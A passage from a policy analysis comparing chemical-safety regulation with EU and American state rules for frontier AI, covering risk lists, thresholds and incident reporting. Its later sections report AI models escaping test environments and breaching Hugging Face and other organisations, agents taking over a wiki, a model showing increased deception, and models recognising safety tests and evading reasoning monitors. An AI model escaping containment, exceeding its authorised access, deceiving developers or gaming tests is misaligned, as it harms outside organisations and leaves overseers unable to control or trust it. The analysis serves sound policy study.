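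The files that do exist often have gaps. In 2018 ECHA checked 286 of them and found that about 74% lacked required information. ECHA tends to pick files that look weak, so that share doesn't describe the whole register. But German government scientists, who reviewed files for high-volume chemicals more systematically, also reported in 2018 that about a third clearly broke the rules. ECHA had to check only 5% of files in each tonnage band, a minimum the EU then raised to 20%. While ECHA and a company discussed missing tests, the company could usually keep selling the chemical.

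Producers have little incentive to look hard for hazards, because testing costs money and they may lose the product if a test finds one. Many therefore rely on "read-across", arguing that a substance is so similar to a tested one that it needs no test of its own. ECHA often rejects these arguments as poorly supported. Companies can thus benefit from similarity both when they replace a banned molecule with a close relative and when they use another chemical's safety data instead of testing that relative.

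Outside checks are also limited after a ban. A third of EU countries carried out no targeted checks for restricted PFAS between 2020 and 2025, according to the auditors' survey.

### Lists and safety files for frontier models

A law that lists particular dangerous capabilities or sets a threshold of computing power resembles a ban on single substances. The threshold is easier to avoid. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold of 10^26, and make up the difference with better data or by letting the model compute for longer when it answers. That model might be as dangerous as one the state laws cover.

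The comparison with BPA fits dangerous AI capabilities less well. Receipt makers replaced BPA with BPS because they needed something to make the print appear, but an AI developer doesn't need its chatbot to help with nerve gas and gains nothing by having it help with another weapon instead. Attackers are the most likely to look for substitutes, and may turn to whatever method the filters don't cover. Cyberattack skills are an exception because programmers pay for models that find flaws in software, so AI developers want to keep as much of that ability as the rules allow.

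A rule could instead cover a whole group of capabilities, such as any that would let a few people cause mass death, and require developers to look for cases that no list mentions. This would close many of the gaps between named risks. But as with the PFAS proposal, regulators would face the difficulty of deciding where the group ends and which useful capabilities to exempt. The PFAS evaluation alone took more than five years, while AI models change every few months.

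The REACH files suggest that developers required to search for unlisted risks may do too little if few people check their work. Finding a new hazard creates costs for a developer, so it has a reason to search briefly and to argue that a new model is similar enough to the last one to need few new tests. ECHA has files on more than 20,000 substances and can examine only a fraction of them closely. But only a few companies release frontier models, so the AI Office could read every safety report in full and repeat some of the tests.

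## Which catastrophic risks the current rules name and which they leave out

The American state laws define catastrophic risk as a fixed set of events, much as RoHS bans a fixed list of substances. The EU's Code of Practice names four risks and also requires developers to search for others.

### Four named risks and a search for more

In the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the four "specified systemic risks" are:

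- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, when a model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to obtain;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, when a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, when a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

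Signatories must always assess these four risks and are also expected to identify others, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. They start from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They list the risks their model might pose, using evidence such as past incidents, near misses and warnings from the AI Office. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to privacy, the environment and economic security. Signatories then analyse how each risk could arise and decide which ones are systemic.

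Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. These conditions can exclude many risks. Biased hiring advice, for example, harms fundamental rights, but weaker models give it too, so a company can argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones.

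A risk that passes the filter can still be treated less strictly than the four named ones. For a named risk, the company must define measurable tiers of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For any other risk, it may choose a different standard if tiers are unsuitable. Harmful manipulation is a named risk, but OpenAI's framework has no tiers for it, so OpenAI appears to be using an exception that the Code allows only for unnamed risks.

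Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that early drafts also named infringement of fundamental rights. The final version instead lists it among the five types of risk from which the search for risks begins.

### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the California statute, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

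- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acts without meaningful human supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. Information from other foundation models doesn't count as public, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. Under the New York State Senate text, a fall in share value also doesn't count as property damage.

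On a plain reading, the definition covers a cyberattack only if no human is supervising. It therefore leaves out a very familiar kind of attack, in which a gang uses a model to write malware but chooses the targets and directs the attack itself, however much damage results. The clause on weapons has no such condition, so it covers a person who uses a model to make nerve gas.

### Which developers the thresholds catch

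The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, and the EU sets its at 10^25. The state threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, but not the computation a model uses when it answers.

Most state duties apply only to companies whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. A new company that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing can train a frontier model without writing a safety framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model on release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

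California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the statute, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

In the EU, the worry is that the threshold covers too many models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025. One provider can have several models, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks, but a regulator that has to read hundreds of reports will read each one less carefully.

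### What specialists rank highest

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It has sections on eight risks, which it doesn't rank: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy. The report covers all four risks the EU names, though its section on weapons leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

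This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people worked on both documents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Daniel Privitera, who advised Bengio on the report, was a vice-chair of that group.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger panel did rank the risks. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. They rated severity from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance, within five years, of a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

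Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts expected the most severe harm from these five:

- dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-replication (average severity 3.49, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe);
- competition between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems (also 3.49, with a 16.6% chance);
- AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks;
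- centralization of power;
- false information.

The panel also considered a future with pragmatic safety measures. It still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralization of power.

These percentages are more useful for comparing risks than as forecasts. Even with safety measures, the panel gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be more than

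1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

The categories overlap, so the combined chance implied by the panel's answers is probably lower. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may have imagined different kinds of harm for the same risk, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold. The prospect of financial losses probably influenced the answers a lot, because a $100 billion loss is much easier to imagine than a million deaths.

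The panel's threshold for a catastrophe is also 20,000 times higher than the states' for deaths and 100 times higher for financial damage. An incident that killed 60 people would count only as "substantial" on the survey's scale, two levels below "catastrophic".

The research project AI Impacts found similar worries in an earlier survey. In 2023, it asked 2,778 AI researchers which scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. About 86% chose the spread of false information, 73% dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% worsening inequality.

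Experts disagree much more about the most extreme outcomes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave about 0.4%.

They also disagree about whether to start with extreme risks. Those who put present harms first point out that discrimination, privacy violations and deepfake fraud already hurt people every day, while nobody has measured the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to focus on risks that arise at the frontier, and they expect a separate United Nations panel to consider the broader concerns.

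The case for a narrow frontier law is that other laws already cover many present harms. The GDPR applies to personal data whether or not a frontier model processes it, but before 2025 hardly any law required developers to check whether their models could help make a weapon. This is a good reason to leave ordinary privacy violations out of frontier law, but a weaker one for leaving out unemployment or concentration of power, because existing laws do much less about them and the panel in 2025 considered both potentially catastrophic.

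### How the rules compare with the rankings

In the table, "named" means a rule lists the risk or creates a specific duty about it. "Reachable" means a developer could have to assess the risk under a general clause or because it might lead to a named risk. The state column covers all three laws.

| Risk | EU Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named |
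| Cyberattacks | Named | Named only if no human meaningfully supervises |
| Manipulation of large populations | Named | Not reached |
| Theft of model weights | Named | Named |
| Internal deployment | Reachable | Named |
| Automated AI research | Reachable | Reachable |
| Interacting agents | Reachable | Reachable |
| Open-weight release | Reachable | Reachable |
| Concentration of power | Reachable | Not reached |
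| Harms that build up without a single incident | Reachable | Not reached |
| Race between developers | Not reached | Not reached |

A developer that follows the stricter rule in each row has specific duties on six of the twelve risks. The Code imposes the duties on five of them, and the states add the sixth, internal deployment.

**Theft of model weights.** Signatories of the Code must protect a model's weights, its trained parameters, against insiders, including the model itself, and against outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million. They must also consider other attackers they expect, which could include governments. The duty doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would prefer the more capable model, but it includes no method for comparing two models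 when the one that is weaker overall is better at biology.

The state laws require large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovers spies have copied its best model would therefore not have to report the theft on that ground until someone is hurt.

The state laws are clearer on internal deployment. They require frameworks to cover risks from a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The Illinois General Assembly text also requires a review before a company uses a model "extensively internally".

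Signatories of the Code promise to stop developing or using a model, including internally, if its risks are unacceptable. But the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. A model that a company never sells in Europe may fall outside the AI Act, partly because of a disputed exemption for research.

**Automated AI research.** The EU entry is "reachable" because the Code treats automation mainly as a possible cause of other risks. It could arguably be "named", because the Code's definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models on their own. Developers must also report how they use a model to develop others. If researchers stay in control but progress becomes too fast for anyone to test new models properly, none of the Code's four named risks quite fits. The state laws cover automated research only if it could lead to one of the events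 they list.

The Code lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as possible sources of risk, while the state definition concerns what a single frontier model does. If thousands of trading agents built on five companies' models set off a market crash, each company could argue that its own model did not materially contribute. The lost share value would not count as property damage under New York's law anyway.

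Neither regime bans **open-weight release**. The Code requires safeguards suited to how a company distributes its model, and it recognises that people may remove them. Under the state laws, letting others copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report. But these duties offer little protection after release, because nobody can recall the copies.

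The Code lists **concentration of power** only as an example of a risk companies might identify, and each company decides whether it applies. A developer would have to conclude that its own model could give someone, perhaps the developer itself, too much power, and then tell a regulator. The state laws don't mention the risk. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so their definition wouldn't cover a federal government that used AI to entrench itself by legal means.

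Assessing models one at a time can't capture the risk of a race between developers, because a race depends on how companies respond to each other. Common rules may still reduce this risk by making it harder for one company to gain time by skipping tests.

The rules cover the panel's worries about weapons and dangerous capabilities fairly well, but cover its other worries much less. Neither regime names three of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with safety measures: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralization of power. The Code's search could identify them, but environmental harm would probably have trouble passing the filter, since data centers use energy and water whether or not the models they run are at the frontier.

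### Whether the rules lock in the wrong risks

Critics of a strictest-rule default worry that it will make developers focus on minor hazards and neglect catastrophic ones. This worry is partly justified for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, because a company can comply with them all without ever testing whether its model could help with a biological weapon.

The complaint is much weaker against the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Three of the Code's four named risks could plausibly kill very large numbers of people, and the fourth, manipulation, could badly damage democratic politics. The state laws cover only what they define as catastrophic risk.

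The lists also began as a record of what specialists and companies already believed. Soder and Prović argue that the Code mostly gives legal weight to an existing international consensus, and the leading developers had written safety frameworks before any of these laws applied. If so, the lists can't have diverted much work at first. They could do more harm later, if the evidence changes and developers keep testing for the risks that experts worried about in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

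The Code's search for other risks is meant to prevent this, but developers have the same reason to search briefly as chemical producers have under REACH. A company that identifies a fifth systemic risk has to write scenarios, run tests, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and justify why the risk is acceptable, while one that finds none only has to describe its search. Counting the Model Reports that identify a systemic risk beyond the four would be a good test of whether the EU's list is keeping developers' attention on the risks it names. Only the AI Office can easily do this, because companies publish at most a summary of their reports.

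Lock-in is more likely under the state laws because they don't require developers to search for other risks. A developer may do so, but its framework has to cover only the listed events. California officials review each year which models and developers count as frontier, but not which risks count as catastrophic.

### Four hundred hospitals

The size and single-incident tests can miss serious harm. Suppose a developer with $300 million in revenue trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations. Over a year, a gang uses the model to break into 400 hospitals and demand ransoms, picking each target and supervising each attack. An attack costs a hospital $5 million on average, and in half of the attacks one patient dies because treatment comes too late. The total is $2 billion in damage and 200 deaths, well above both of the states' thresholds for harm.

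The state laws don't apply to this developer. The table changes one fact at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

| Change | Result under the state laws |
|---|---|
| None | The model is too small to be covered |
| Further training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations | The developer has only the lighter duties |
| Revenue passes $500 million | The developer needs a safety framework, but attacks like these are not a catastrophic risk |
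| A single unsupervised agent carries out all 400 attacks at once through one software flaw | The attacks probably count as a catastrophe |

Every row has the same number of deaths. The rows differ in the size of the model and the company, whether a person supervises, and whether the attacks form a "single incident", a term the statutes don't define.

The original model is already above the EU's threshold, and the EU names cyber offence as a risk, so the developer would have to test for it before selling the model there. If the developer also used the resulting safeguards in America, a hospital in Ohio would benefit from a European rule in a case that Ohio's neighbors don't regulate.

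The state test depends on whether the most harmful single incident exceeds the legal threshold, but the harm to society is the sum of all incidents. That sum can approach the number of incidents multiplied by the threshold without any incident passing the test. For example, twelve incidents that each cost $900 million add up to $10.8 billion.

The single-incident test is defensible because it keeps ordinary crime out of a law about catastrophes and gives companies a fairly clear target. It also applies to what a model could foreseeably do, not only to what has happened. A model that can help break into 400 hospitals may also be able to carry out a larger attack by itself, so a large developer would probably have to test the same skills anyway. When harm builds up slowly, people also have time to notice it and pass another law.

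This defence works better for the hospitals than for concentration of power. A company or government may become too powerful without any single incident marking the change, and by the time people notice, it may be able to block the law that would restrain it.

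## What the rules changed in developers' conduct during 2026

Loss of control is one of the few risks that both the EU and the American states name. In July 2026 OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that several of its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of organisations as three.

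The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which uses machine-written summaries, contains differing accounts of the damage at Hugging Face. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no customer data was lost. A later entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), reports that four more platforms were breached and some data was removed. The entries can both be true if the removed data did not belong to customers. Neither mentions an injury.

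These incidents were an early test of the new rules, because the hazard was on the EU's list, the developers had signed the Code of Practice, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers within days of the disclosures.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is "placed on the market or put into service". In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, concludes that the breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting duty, because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents only for models on the market, and this model was unreleased and the test was internal.

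Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises his interview with Euronews, in which he said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He also called it a stretch to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's definitions support him on this point, since putting a system into service means supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to supply Hugging Face with the agent that broke in.

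The European Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected some customers in the EU.

The Commission's best textual support is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would be odd if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. Article 2(8) also does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such a test as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

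Critics of the Commission's reading can answer that Article 55 binds only *providers*, and that a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. On that view, a company that sells a model must consider risks that arose during development, but has no duty for a model it keeps in-house. This reading fits the wording better but fits the purpose of a law about large-scale risks much worse.

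The dispute matters less to the Hugging Face case than it seems to, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out. The exemption covers only work done before release, so it is hard to apply to Sol. But the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If that model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

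Between testing and sale, a company's own staff may also use a model for their work. Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On that reading, the exemption would end once employees began to rely on a model, although Apollo Research acknowledges that the position of general-purpose models remains uncertain.

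Keeping a dangerous model off the market is usually the cautious choice. Under the narrow reading of the Act, however, it would also keep the model outside the law, even if the company went on running it in tests that can harm outsiders.

### What the state laws require

The American state laws avoid the dispute about release because they cover internal use directly. California's law applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a model above its computing threshold.

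The states are much less demanding about which incidents a developer must report. California's statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

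Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage from the Hugging Face breach, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but the exclusion doesn't cover a test of hacking skill. Still, leaving a test environment isn't necessarily deception, and Küsters reports that concealment was not the main problem here. OpenAI could therefore reasonably argue that California did not require a report.

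| | EU Act and Code | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies before release | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that triggers a report | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Similar to California |
| Usual deadline | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for most other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
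| A Hugging Face breach by an unreleased model alone | Probably no duty on the narrow reading | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |

The bottom row shows a limit of the composite standard that developers face. A company that obeys every regime meets the strictest requirement on each point only if the requirements are independent. Here they are not, because each law requires a report only when an incident meets two conditions, one on harm and one on reach. The EU has the lower threshold for harm and California has the wider reach, so neither law requires a report of an incident that falls below California's threshold and outside the EU law's reach.

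Outsiders can't easily check whether either company reported to California, because the state exempts these reports from its public-records law.

### What OpenAI reported to the EU

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The notification is some evidence that the law affected OpenAI's conduct, though the company also had to explain the breach to its victim and the public.

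OpenAI reported later incidents less consistently. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

OpenAI filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office, had found the agents. The company confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters had established that its leaders knew weeks earlier. The Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The Next Web notes that nothing was stolen and that no one has demonstrated measurable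 harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied.

A regulator concerned with loss of control would most want to know about cases like the wiki, which served as a warning but did little harm. Reporting rules that apply only once harm has occurred are poorly suited to such warnings. They also depend on the developer noticing what its agents did.

### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed them two days later. She told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. According to Constantin, she added in October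 that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. Euractiv gives the same figure for companies that had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, while the questions about safety went only to some developers of the most advanced models. The total therefore overstates the attention to catastrophic risk, and the AI Office's enforcement seems to have begun mostly with copyright, judging by the number of letters.

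A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The Commission's detailed procedures for model evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

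OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The European Commission notes that the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts had held a special meeting on loss of control and monitoring on 9 October.

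The requests had not led to any finding or fine by early December. Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The requests have obliged both developers to account for their practices, but there is no public evidence yet that either company changed its practices as a result.

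### Why developers slowed down

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its security and monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Judging by the date of the incident, OpenAI did this before the AI Office had formally asked it anything.

Developers also faced pressure from several sources that did not depend on a law about frontier models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. More than a thousand people working at AI companies signed a July letter asking for a way to pace development. Bot Mutiny lists document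 demands from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and a nonprofit's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

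This is the clearest case in 2026 of a safety test stopping a frontier release, and OpenAI cited its own standard as the reason. It dropped the planned release altogether, which suggests a concern that went beyond one market. If OpenAI had been worried only about European regulation, it could have launched in America and delayed the European release, as developers have done before. The law may still have mattered, because to sell the model in Europe, OpenAI would have had to justify the remaining risks to a regulator that had just begun asking questions, and a failed internal test would have been awkward to explain.

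Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that the industry improve its models more slowly. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with desks, badges and access close to that of its own risk staff.

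Anthropic put this into practice on 15 October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto the reports. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

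About a month later, OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors, from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The practice spread from one developer to its main rival faster than any of the frontier laws spread.

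On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

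Companies' stated reasons are imperfect evidence of their motives. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were also arguing for industry-led safety standards while governments examined the hacking incidents, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. A developer that wants to help write the rules benefits from showing restraint. Voluntary measures that no existing law requires can therefore be partly a response to expected rules.

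### How much of this EU law already required

Constantin (2026) objects in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of Amodei's September plan had been binding in the EU since August 2025, and that his post never mentions Europe. If that is right, the measures look more like overdue compliance than voluntary restraint.

The argument is right about the basic duties in Article 55, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting, but weaker on the measures that made news in the autumn.

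| Measure | Closest EU requirement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a model that fails alignment tests | Evaluate the model and mitigate its risks; under the Code, don't proceed if they are unacceptable | Large, though the company sets much of the standard |
| Embedded outside assessors | None in Article 55; the Code calls for external evaluators, with exceptions | Partial, since the Code doesn't require staff-like access |
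| Delaying a training run by six weeks | Under the Code, don't continue development if the risks are unacceptable | Small, since Anthropic did not claim that they were |
| Waiting 14 days before using a model for capabilities research | None | None |
| Coordinating the pace of development with competitors | None; the Act grants no exemption from competition law | None |

Amodei asked the American government for help with an agreement among competitors to slow down, because such an agreement may break antitrust law. The AI Act would not have solved that problem.

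The measures that go furthest beyond the law mostly concern the months before release, when the Act's reach is most disputed, so they are hard to attribute to fear of a European fine. The Code gives developers a reason to test a model and to stop if it looks too dangerous, but it leaves the speed of development largely to them.

Anthropic's waiting period is voluntary, so the company could cancel it next year without breaking any law. It would face considerable pressure to do so if a rival gained a large lead in the meantime.

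### What a safety report can establish

The laws mostly require developers to produce documents, so their value depends on whether a good document is evidence of a safe model. In October 2026, METR reviewed a document of this kind, a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Misaligned models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic wrote the report for its own safety policy, but the EU's Model Reports call for a similar argument.

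In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was correct to conclude that the risk was low. METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

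A conclusion that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited stops holding as models improve. A company could publish nearly the same report for a more capable successor, with the same tests and reassuring results, even though the main reason for the low risk had disappeared.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and thought after seeing them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Under the Code, the AI Office normally receives Model Reports without redactions, so it is better placed than the public to judge a company's safeguards, if it has the staff to question what it reads. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power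 and test results.

Tests become less informative if a model can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect emissions tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests and reports more signs of such detection than before. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

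A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one in ten new models is dangerous, and that 95% of safe models pass a test. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it, and none of those that do, because they behave well while it lasts. If no model recognises the test, the chance that a model which passed is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

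The table repeats the calculation for higher rates of recognition. All the inputs are invented.

| Dangerous models that recognise the test | Dangerous models caught | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.3% |
| Half | 40% | 6.6% |
| Nine in ten | 8% | 9.7% |

The chance was 10% before any test, so the regulator learns almost nothing from a pass in the bottom row. The developer's paperwork would look the same in all three cases.

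OpenAI's finding about test recognition makes good results harder to interpret. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which could mean that they are safer at work, or partly that they are better at spotting a simulation. The finding doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse when it believes the situation is real, since a model may notice that a task looks artificial and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere.

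Monitoring real use avoids some of this difficulty, but Küsters argues that raising an alarm in time is much harder than finding a suspicious passage in a model's reasoning after an incident, because developers have to watch millions of runs. Suppose 10 runs in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless runs. Staff then have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find the 9 dangerous runs. A developer's framework could accurately describe this system as "continuous monitoring", but reviewers might still miss a dangerous run.

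Publishing such weaknesses is still useful. OpenAI's system card gave outsiders a reason to discount its test scores, and METR could challenge Anthropic's argument because the company had written it in enough detail. Both documents made it harder for the developers to present a passed test as proof of safety, though neither made a model safer by itself.

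## How a global default can be corrected once it has spread

If models can recognise safety tests, regulators will eventually have to replace some of those tests. This gets harder once developers everywhere have built their processes around the old ones.

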